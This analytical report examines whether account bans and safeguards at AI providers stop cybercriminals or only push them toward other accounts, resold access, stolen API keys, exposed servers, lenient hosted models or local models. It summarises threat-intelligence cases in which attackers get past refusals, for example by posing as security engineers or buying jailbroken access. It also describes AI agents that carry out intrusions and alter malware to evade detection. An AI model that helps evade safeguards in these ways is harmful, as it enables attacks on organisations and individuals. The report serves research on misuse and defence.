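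Hughes and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that if AI were giving criminals a large advantage, someone would be selling tools or guides based on it, as happened with earlier innovations in cybercrime. They found no serious malware on sale with AI built in. The argument is reasonable for methods that people can profit from selling, but weaker for methods that lose their value once widely known. The VoidLink developer, for example, had little reason to explain the process to strangers.

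Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence on criminal activity, recorded more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for illicit purposes in the first half of 2026. It also found that individuals were increasingly running automated tools locally, so they had less need to look for specialist services on public forums. If Flashpoint is right, successful local use would reduce forum activity, and a researcher could easily mistake the decline for a lack of interest. Flashpoint has a commercial reason to emphasize threats, but its explanation is plausible.

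*How Hackers Are Thinking About AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, who analyzed more than 160 forum conversations over seven months. They too found curiosity mixed with doubts about how well AI worked, and worries about how using it would affect criminals' operational security, meaning their ability to avoid exposure. One would expect such worries if monitoring deterred some people. But this study also relied on forum conversations, so it could have missed the same private users.

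Another weakness is that the data from Hughes and colleagues end in July 2026, before the release of that autumn's strongest open-weight models, so forum members' low opinion of local models may already be out of date. A local model also doesn't have to match the best hosted one to be useful. According to an article in Lawfare, an attacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and met very little resistance could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, because routine hacking no longer requires the most advanced AI. If so, the second part of the case will weaken first for ordinary crimes, where an adequate model is enough, and last for work that depends on having a better model than the defenders.

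### Fraud discussions on Dread

A study of fraud provides a partial check on the forum findings. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large discussion site on the dark web. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from acquiring technical tools and stolen data to forging identities and laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

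Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30%, contained any of the AI terms. Monthly mentions rose roughly twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but 62% of all mentions were in one hacking community. The terms appeared in about 1% of the content there, compared with 0.05% in the community about attacking banks and 0.04% in the one about laundering. The bank-attack community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and the laundering community after 27 months.

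According to the paper, this evidence "only partially" supports the common account that AI lowers barriers and spreads the ability to commit crime. People who develop techniques had taken up AI as a subject, but there was little sign that it had changed how others carried out fraud or moved the money. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more replies than other posts, which suggests that members had come to see it as ordinary.

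These results are consistent with the limited adoption that Hughes and colleagues describe, but they come from one site and measure mentions rather than use. Someone can send a scam letter written by ChatGPT without ever mentioning ChatGPT on Dread. The overall figure of 0.30% also includes almost five years before ChatGPT existed, so it understates recent interest.

We can learn even less about safeguards from the Dread study, because Sundriyal and colleagues did not examine whether fraudsters had tried AI and been refused. A money launderer who sees no use for a chatbot would look the same in the data as one who gave up after several refusals, because neither would mention AI. Researchers could begin to separate the two by checking whether requests for jailbreaks, and the prices of services that provide them, rise after a company tightens its safeguards.

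## Who is in the banned accounts

AI providers can see what misusers actually ask AI to do, rather than just what people say about it on forums. The most detailed description of these misusers so far is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyzes 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

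Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarized what each user did and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. It kept only accounts with enough detail to match. Someone who asked for a virus once, was refused and gave up would probably be left out, so the sample may well contain too few beginners.

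The sample is also tiny compared with the total number of accounts Anthropic bans. In the second half of 2025 alone, the company banned about 1,700 times as many accounts for all reasons, though Guru and colleagues don't say how many of those bans were for hacking. The sample excludes anyone who escaped Anthropic's notice and anyone who used only other companies' services or a local model.

Each account received a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

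- up to 35 points for the person, including how clear their intent was, how skilled they were and how they tried to avoid detection
- up to 35 points for the model's contribution, including how far it could help with the harm and which product the person used
- up to 30 points for the actual or potential damage

Claude itself graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools. It considered how much expertise the work required, how capable the person seemed, and whether their tools were custom-made or off-the-shelf.

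Guru and colleagues added the three parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplication would give a score of zero to anyone who lacked one of them. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. If that user got 5 points for the person, 30 for the model's contribution and 15 for potential damage, the total would be 50, slightly above the sample's average of 46.8. Someone with a high score may therefore be unskilled and may not be a criminal.

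### What the scores reveal about skill

More skilled people scored somewhat higher on the other components of their score on average, but there were many exceptions. The correlation between skill grade and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in those components. More skilled people also used only slightly more techniques. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

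Anthropic attributes the low correlation to AI now doing technical work that attackers once had to do themselves. That is plausible, but random grading errors could also have weakened the correlation. Claude graded people partly on activity that Claude had carried out for them. It might have mistaken a beginner with a ready-made attack program for an expert, or an expert who typed terse instructions for a beginner.

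The way accounts entered the sample could also weaken the apparent link between skill and risk. Suppose investigators notice only people who are either obviously expert or attempting something very dangerous. The sample would then leave out unskilled people with modest aims, so the unskilled people in it would be unusually dangerous. Skill and risk could be closely related among all misusers and still look almost unrelated in these 832 accounts.

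Whatever its cause, the correlation doesn't show how many of the banned people were skilled. It could be 0.28 in a sample made up mostly of beginners or mostly of experts. Guru and colleagues' written analysis doesn't give the number of people at each skill level, and neither does the chapter on AI in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecommunications company's annual report on data breaches. Both therefore lack the most direct test of whether bans fall mainly on the unskilled.

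Verizon does report how risky the accounts were. In 11 months of the same Anthropic data, covering 793 people, fewer than 1% (at most seven people) had a high or critical risk score. Everyone else was at medium or low risk.

Verizon also measured how unusual the banned users' methods were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This suggests that most of the banned users were doing fairly ordinary things, though experts also use familiar methods when those methods work. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

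The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Since so few accounts reached the high category, nearly all of the increase must have come from medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or middling skill asking for help with working inside networks they had already broken into. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. The share would rise, too, if investigators kept fewer detailed records of low-risk accounts.

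If the increase is real, it weakens the idea that hosted services mostly catch harmless amateurs. But the most dangerous work was still uncommon. Only 54 of the 832 people used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, while 560 used it to write malware.

### Skilled people whom Anthropic caught

Anthropic has also banned people who are clearly not amateurs. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

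One was a Russian espionage operation, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, modified it until it was no longer detected. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records in a separate break-in at a North African government agency.

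This group evidently still found Claude worth the risk, although the forecast that well-resourced attackers will move to local models implies that a group like this would be among the first to leave.

In another operation, a group in Changsha, China, targeted roughly fifty organizations and searched for unknown flaws in security software. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They used a hosted service, although they had the skills to consider running a local model. They may not have had the money for the hardware.

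Anthropic also banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a software company in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, and accidentally exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of their own access tokens.

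These cases are good evidence that hosted services catch some skilled people, but an impressive attack no longer proves that the attacker was skilled. Anthropic warns investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is responsible. The students' education and the espionage group's history are some independent evidence of their ability. We know less about the ability of a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. AI may have supplied much of the skill that the campaign seemed to require.

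Anthropic also caught these people only after they had done a lot of damage. The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. If Anthropic stops most beginners within a day and most experts after several months, a count of bans would not show that the experts had far more time to do harm.

Outside tips can also lead providers to accounts. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. The company began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary organization Wagner. People whom journalists or intelligence agencies already watch may be easier for a provider to find than equally skilled people who are unknown.

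### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven cases: two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one group of accounts that sought information about Americans and drafted deceptive emails to them. None centers on malware. The difference from Anthropic's cases could reflect who uses each service, but it could just as easily reflect what each company's investigators look for and choose to publish.

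One scam, probably based in Cambodia, used a fake dating agency to defraud Indonesian men. It had separate teams for finding victims and talking to them, and used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In at least one conversation, a user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer." The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

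This case is hard to classify by skill or wealth. The business had money and could build its own automated chatbot, but some of its workers made little effort to hide what they were doing. Banning those workers' accounts also affects the business.

One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a much larger program with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that ran locally.

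This fits both main views about hosted safeguards. A well-resourced organization did much of its work where OpenAI couldn't see it, as critics of the safeguards would predict. But OpenAI learned about the program because someone asked for help with office paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that behaved similarly. They probably belonged to people in China running an influence campaign, who had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed how to keep the campaign secret.

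### Why published cases make misusers look more sophisticated

Anthropic cautions that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The company has good reason to choose them, because other companies' security teams can learn more from a new kind of attack than from another failed attempt to write a virus. Publishing such cases also makes a provider look vigilant and its models look powerful.

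Publishing only the most interesting cases can make experts seem much more common among banned users than they are. Suppose a company bans 1,000 hackers, 980 of them beginners and 20 experts, and publishes the ten most interesting cases. All ten could involve experts, even though experts were 2% of the people banned. In Verizon's data, fewer than 1% of accounts reached high risk, and the gap between that figure and Anthropic's case studies is about what one would expect from this kind of selection.

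Even a complete breakdown of bans by skill wouldn't show whether enforcement is unequal, because we would also need to know who escaped detection. Suppose 900 beginners and 100 experts misuse a hosted service, which detects 30% of the beginners and 10% of the experts. The provider would ban 270 beginners and 10 experts, so experts would make up under 4% of the bans. They would make up about the same share at a service that detected everyone at the same rate, if 4% of its misusers were experts.

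### VoidLink and the people whom nobody bans

A skilled person can misuse a commercial AI service without the provider being the one to expose them, as happened with the malware VoidLink. One developer built it in under a week with the paid version of TRAE, a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The developer specified what they wanted, and the AI agent drew up a 30-week plan for three teams of programmers and then wrote the code itself. Check Point Research describes the result as a professional-quality system for controlling Linux machines, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in.

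TRAE's planning files revealed the AI's role in VoidLink. The developer appears to have copied them to a server along with the code, and according to SC Media, they were found through a folder left open to the internet. If the developer had deleted them, nobody would count VoidLink as misuse of AI.

Before VoidLink, most solid evidence of AI-generated malware came from inexperienced people or from programs that largely copied existing open-source malware, according to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026). Skilled developers may have been slower to use AI. Investigators may also have missed the better examples, because clumsy code is more likely to reveal how it was made.

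VoidLink's developer was found through carelessness, and the case doesn't show how many other skilled people have gone unnoticed. It is still a reason not to assume that providers will eventually catch everyone who misuses a hosted service. The argument for hosted safeguards depends on the detection rate, which nobody outside the providers knows for people this capable.

### Country, language, age and income

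To know whether enforcement falls mainly on poor people, we would need figures on who loses their accounts. Anthropic (2026) publishes the total number of bans but doesn't break it down by income, country, language or age, or by the reason for the ban, such as hacking or fraud. A provider knows whether someone pays for a subscription, but usually has no reason to know how much they earn.

A second Anthropic publication, the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), covers parts of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. It explains that Anthropic uses specialized versions of Claude to detect different kinds of violation, but it doesn't describe the people whose accounts the company closed.

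A user's country can itself be the reason for a ban. The total includes people who used Claude from unsupported regions, perhaps only for help with homework, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Case studies give more personal details, but mostly as clues to who was responsible. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), for example, mentions that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which disguise a person's location. Plenty of harmless people do both. We can't tell from the cases whether someone who writes in Chinese, Russian or French is more likely to be banned than someone who makes the same request in English. The cases also include little about age, apart from an occasional detail such as the Changsha operators being undergraduates.

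There is just as little evidence on whether a provider is more likely to catch poorer users. VoidLink's developer used a paid service, a ShinyHunters affiliate ran ten rented servers, and the activist stole access instead of paying for it. These examples show only that people with very different resources use hosted services.

One person or group can also hold many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's own models. That is four times as many accounts as in Anthropic's whole study of hackers. A few groups like this could add thousands of bans to the total, and those bans would reveal almost nothing about the typical misuser.

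### Wrongful bans

Anthropic's appeals figures are more informative because they show how often it reversed bans over two years. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
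| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the second half of 2024, the earliest period covered, Anthropic reversed about one ban for every 24 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the first half of 2025, bans fell by more than a third, but Anthropic received almost as many appeals as before. In the second half of 2025, it reversed bans in a similarly small share of appeals.

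In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous six months, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The new bans may also have been made for different reasons that were easier to dispute. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

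We also can't tell from these figures how many bans were wrongful. In the first half of 2026, there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 banned accounts. If just 1% of the bans nobody appealed were wrong, Anthropic would have made another 110,000 mistakes, more than twice as many as it corrected. If the 10.6% reversal rate applied to every ban, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than fraudsters with dozens of spare accounts. Some successful appeals may also have come from guilty people with a convincing story.

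Most bans have no visible legal consequences. Anthropic reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, while government requests for user data covered fewer than 100 accounts. But losing an account can be serious for someone who relies on it for work or study. The campaign group No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users often have only "a form and silence," while a public post can sometimes get a company to reconsider. If so, people with a large online following have an advantage unrelated to whether they broke the rules.

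Security students and independent researchers seem especially exposed to mistaken bans, because much of the activity Anthropic observed in the 832 accounts, such as writing malware and avoiding security software, is also part of authorized testing. A student working alone may have only a personal account and the appeal form, while a large security company can explain itself through a sales contact or apply for verified access.

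The distinction isn't always clear even when investigators know a lot about someone. Anthropic found that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have received bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. A provider that accepted a record of legitimate research as proof that someone is harmless would therefore let some criminals through, but one that ignored it would ban more honest researchers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 42,000 people whose bans it reversed were students or researchers, so we can't tell how often it bans them by mistake.

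People can also lose access because of someone else's conduct. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, describes recent reports of entire companies losing access to Claude. In such cases, one suspicious user could cause every colleague to lose access. The published totals would include the closed accounts but not show how many of their owners had done anything wrong.

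## Where blocked users go

A provider usually can't see what someone does after it closes their account. A person who loses access to ChatGPT or Claude can give up, download a local model, or carry on in several other ways, most of which still involve a company's servers.

| What the blocked user does | Who could still notice the misuse |
|---|---|
| Stops | There is nothing to notice |
| Opens another account with the same provider | The same provider |
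| Uses a less strict hosted service | The new provider, if it looks |
| Buys access from a reseller | The provider behind the reseller, but under the reseller's account |
| Uses stolen credentials | The provider, but under the victim's name |
| Uses a stranger's exposed server | The server's owner, who may not know it is open |
| Runs a local model | Nobody |

Every route in the table except stopping is displacement, but only running a model locally is displacement to local tools. The distinction matters because when a misuser leaves OpenAI for another hosted service, OpenAI can no longer see what they do, but the new provider can. Nobody seems to have followed a group of banned users to count how many take each route, so the evidence comes from individual cases, surveys of the criminal market and studies of what people do when something other than AI is blocked.

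### A hacker who relied on DeepSeek

The best-documented case comes from Unit 42, the threat-research group at security company Palo Alto Networks. It concerns a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who went by the names knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker controlled an AI agent through Telegram messages. In response to one, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and put the hacker's entire workspace online, including access keys, target lists and logs of the agent's work.

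The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out commands by itself, and used DeepSeek as the model. Unit 42 recovered one long session from May 7, 2026, and found no human instructions in it after the initial task. The agent searched for computers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. One had a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because of how its owner had set it up.

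DeepSeek then decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort. It compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which ran on 25,209 exposed machines in China. It sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and the agent couldn't find one. The log ends after it scanned more than 50 other machines without success.

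The hacker carried out the successful attacks by hand, taking data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and running commands on 11 other systems. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) describes the three breaches as achieved with DeepSeek, but Unit 42 lists them as manual work.

The hacker had also tried American tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after repeated attempts it disabled an account it believes was part of the campaign. OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings. The hacker's Claude Code history had only ten entries: connection tests, checks on which model was running and one request to install software. None asked for help with an attack, so they don't show whether Claude would have refused.

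Unit 42 thinks the American companies' controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. That is plausible, but Unit 42 doesn't give dates for OpenAI's refusals or its ban, so we can't tell whether the hacker turned to DeepSeek afterwards or preferred it from the start. The hacker also ran a news feed that used DeepSeek to pick out exploitable software flaws, and had set up four other Chinese models. Unit 42 also says the hacker's light use of American tools looks like someone comparing products, in which case OpenAI's ban may have changed very little.

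DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the hacker could have run the model privately. But the settings Unit 42 recovered show that the agent connected directly to DeepSeek's API. The other Chinese models also ran on a company's servers. Every request in the May session therefore passed through a provider that could have logged it, refused it or closed the account. At most, the safeguards pushed the hacker from a strict hosted service to a lenient one.

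Unit 42 found the hacker through an exposed workspace rather than a provider's records, and a local model would probably have left traces there too. The lack of such traces is therefore stronger evidence that the hacker didn't use a local model than it would be in a report by OpenAI or Anthropic, which can see only their own users.

### Chinese groups and the price of better models

A month later, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that other Chinese hackers also favored DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), TeamT5 found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to handle mundane tasks and develop malware. This is a before-and-after comparison, so part of the increase could have other causes, such as new orders from the state or more staff.

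In examples from TeamT5 reported by CybersecAsia, a group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect about 1,000 internet addresses and map companies' domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 believes was DeepSeek. The researchers couldn't link every break-in to a particular model.

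TeamT5 attributes the hackers' preference for DeepSeek to both safeguards and price. The hackers still wanted American models, but getting past those models' safeguards took considerably more effort. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable than DeepSeek but too expensive to use widely, while DeepSeek was cheap, easy to customize and good enough.

This complicates the idea that money lets well-funded offenders escape. Even state-backed groups were limiting their spending, and settled for a weaker model because they needed to run it at scale. A lone fraudster who needs a few hundred answers a month might be able to afford the better model.

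The findings give less evidence about whether these groups ran models locally. Headlines about "open-source AI" describe how a developer releases a model, not where hackers run it. For example, the hacker Unit 42 described used an open-weight model without hosting it. DeepSeek's appeal as a customizable model is only weak evidence that some groups ran their own copies, since customizing a model usually requires control of its weights.

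Some of the groups were still using American services. Slime22 used Claude Code after breaking into a Taiwanese technology company, and its members posed as cybersecurity engineers to get past the safeguards. Deepwatch, a security company, describes another suspected Chinese state operation, aimed at Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, that used DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so how much of that operation Anthropic could see depends on whether it also used a Claude model. Attackers who combine tools this way already have a replacement if a provider bans them.

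### New accounts and resold access

Opening another account is probably the easiest way for a blocked user to continue, as the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator did. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, a survey for the security company Intezer, Fishbein (2026) explains why bans often fail to keep people out. Many providers offer free accounts that need no payment method. Intermediaries will also take cryptocurrency without checking a customer's identity and pay for an ordinary account on their behalf. The provider may still detect the misuse and close the account, but a new one is cheap and the old one doesn't identify its user. Like the gang with spare accounts in the earlier example, these people lose little from a ban and have little reason to run a model locally.

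Others pay for chatbots advertised as uncensored. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho examined this market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro and found that sellers mostly offered jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Xanthorox cost $300 a month and supposedly ran on the seller's own machines, but the researchers' analysis strongly suggested that it passed requests to one or more models from major providers such as Google. The free KawaiiGPT relied on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi.

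They found no criminal group that had built its own model and ran it on its own dedicated infrastructure. Training a competitive model costs far too much, and the downloadable uncensored models were weaker than Xanthorox. Open-weight models have improved since then, so the second reason may no longer hold.

Customers of such services may think they have escaped monitoring even though a large AI company still processes everything they type. The company sees the seller's account, which combines many customers' requests. This makes individual customers harder to identify, but one ban can interrupt service for all of them. If the company bans a seller with 500 customers, its figures will show one closed account.

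Some resellers defraud their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A banned user who buys discounted access could therefore get a worse model and have their account stolen, and someone else's misuse could then appear under their name.

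### Misuse in somebody else's name

A criminal can sell a stolen key or use it for computing that someone else pays for. The key also hides the criminal, because the provider attributes the activity to the key's legitimate owner. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic banned in 2026 used software that switched between stolen keys, so that the requests blended in with those of the companies that owned the keys.

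ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and switched to using them for their own work. One key lasted three weeks, and in that time the person using it broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

Another Russian-speaking criminal took keys from an AI vendor's testing system and used them to keep attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. In a later campaign from the same infrastructure, the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. In all these cases, the thieves took keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

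The owners of stolen keys may have to pay for the thief's usage and explain what happened. A provider that disables a key immediately could also shut down an innocent company's product, while one that investigates first gives the thief more time. These problems depend little on the thief's skill or wealth. The owner is easier to find than the thief because the owner's name is on the account.

It is hard to estimate how many blocked users can get a working key. Fishbein searched files submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and found 647 keys for various AI providers, about 99.5% of which no longer worked. Old keys left in published apps are therefore a poor source of access. But this is weak evidence about keys just stolen from a company's systems, the kind the ShinyHunters affiliates used.

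### Other people's servers

Blocked users can also use a stranger's exposed server for free. SentinelLABS reported 175,108 such servers in January 2026, but fewer are available at any given time, because 36% of them appeared only once in the scans. A core of about 23,000, or 13%, accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Just over 30% of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

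Almost half of the machines allowed the model to use other software, for example to run code, which makes them more useful for hacking than a plain chatbot. At least 201, or about one in 870, gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher because the scan couldn't read every machine's instructions. The count is based on how owners had set up their models, and many of those owners may have had no criminal purpose.

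The survey counts machines that criminals could use, whether or not they have. Fishbein provides some evidence of actual abuse, including an operation called Bizarre Bazaar that sells subscriptions to AI access on other people's exposed servers. Fishbein also scanned about 4,500 machines running various AI programs and found signs that attackers had broken into 14. Fishbein considers exposed servers the most durable way to get free access because no provider can refuse requests or close accounts.

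Even this route sometimes leads back to a monitored service. Some of the machines Fishbein found used their owners' keys to forward requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of running a model themselves. A stranger's requests would then reach the provider's classifiers under the owner's name, as they do with a stolen key.

### Claims of a shift to local models

Some security companies say that criminals are already moving to local models in large numbers. The strongest claim is in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes a "profound operational shift" in the first half of 2026 and says that criminals now produce malicious code and phishing messages "mostly within closed, isolated attacker environments".

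Flashpoint's evidence is an automated analysis of criminal forums and chat channels. Posts can show that people are interested in local models, and sometimes that they have one working, but not what share of criminal AI use happens locally. Flashpoint gives no count of where the models run. The report also describes criminals developing ways around the restrictions on mainstream commercial models, which they would have little reason to do if most had stopped using those models.

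BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), however, seems to suggest that users more often try to get around the restrictions on public models than turn to uncensored ones. The Russian security company analyzed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites. Over 77% were about getting around those restrictions, and 22% were about uncensored models. Discussion increased sharply in December 2025 and January 2026, after the release of several leading models, as forum members tried to make the new models help with illegal requests.

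The 77% doesn't measure use either. People who rely on short-lived jailbreaks have to keep asking for new ones, while someone with a working local model can stay away from the forums. Posts about hosted models could therefore greatly outnumber posts about local ones even if both were used equally often.

The 22% doesn't measure local use, because a subscriber to an uncensored product may well be using a model on the seller's machine. About 30% of the uncensored products that BI.ZONE saw were public models with prompts already added to bypass their restrictions. The rest were open-weight models that someone had retrained to produce malicious material. Some products were free, and others cost between $6 and $990 a month.

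BI.ZONE also tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts had a sensible structure but broken parts, and the worst didn't run. The company concluded that such models could save an experienced criminal time but couldn't make up for a beginner's lack of knowledge. Some forum members had reached a similar view and were advertising for specialists to train better models. So a beginner banned by OpenAI would have gained little from these models in mid-2026, even if installing one was easy.

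Cisco's Talos group found logs of a hacker switching to an uncensored model after a refusal. There are probably many more such cases. But one documented switch and a lot of forum discussion don't establish that most blocked users move to local models. The better-documented cases involve lenient hosted services, replacement accounts and stolen keys. Sexual imagery is an exception, since local tools are well established there.

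### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied for decades whether crime prevented in one place moves to another, which is called displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or identity checks. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or for its opposite, "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls outside the area or activity that the measure targets.

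The reviewers found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of any crime moving elsewhere, whether a little or a lot, not the share of prevented crime that moved. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison of sizes. In those, when crime did move, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the reduction.

The closest equivalent to switching to another AI model is tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by a different method. Researchers found it in 11 of the 49 times they looked for it (22%), according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced check fraud, and researchers found no increase in the other crimes fraudsters might have turned to.

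According to the same guide, career criminals and people who commit crimes for money tend to look for another opportunity when one is blocked, while opportunists often stop. Those who continue prefer targets and methods that resemble what they already know. For a banned ChatGPT user, the most familiar alternative would be another chatbot, not a model they have to install and configure themselves.

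There are good reasons not to apply the 26% figure directly to AI. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* cautions that many of the evaluations were designed too weakly to support confident conclusions. Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders move to a place with no data or to a crime that is harder to detect. This is a limited problem for a study of burglary on neighboring streets but a serious one for local models, where nobody collects data. Switching is also easier for a chatbot user, who can try an alternative in minutes, than for a burglar, who has to travel to another town and learn the area.

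### Age checks on pornography sites

American state laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages are a better comparison in that respect. The largest site, Pornhub, complied in Louisiana and withdrew from nearly all the other states with such laws. Its main rival, XVideos, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws. Users who didn't want to show identification could switch to a free and very similar service, or use a VPN to appear to be in another state.

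Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) measured the response in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* using Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a synthetic control design, which estimates what would have happened in a state if it hadn't adopted the law, based on trends in states that hadn't adopted one. They published their hypotheses and main method in advance, then repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the results changed.

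Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than the estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and those for VPNs were 23.6% higher. Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the increase for XVideos offset only part of Pornhub's decrease. For example, if there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, Pornhub would lose 153 and XVideos would gain 48, a little under a third of the loss. Total searches for the two sites would fall from 400 to 295, or by about 26%.

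Actual displacement was probably larger. The two sites made up only about 40% of the market, so some people must have gone to sites that the study didn't track. Others will have kept using Pornhub through a VPN. In Louisiana, the first state to act, the rise in VPN searches faded quickly, but someone who has installed a VPN doesn't need to search for one again. The data cover searches, not visits, although the two were closely correlated for both sites. The data also can't separate children from adults, so the study doesn't show whether the laws kept children out.

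The difference between the gross and the net reduction is the result that carries over best to AI. Looking only at Pornhub would overestimate the fall in searches across the two sites by almost half (153 instead of 105). An AI company that sees misuse of its own service drop by 153 cases after a new safeguard is in the same position, because it can't see the cases that reappear at a competitor.

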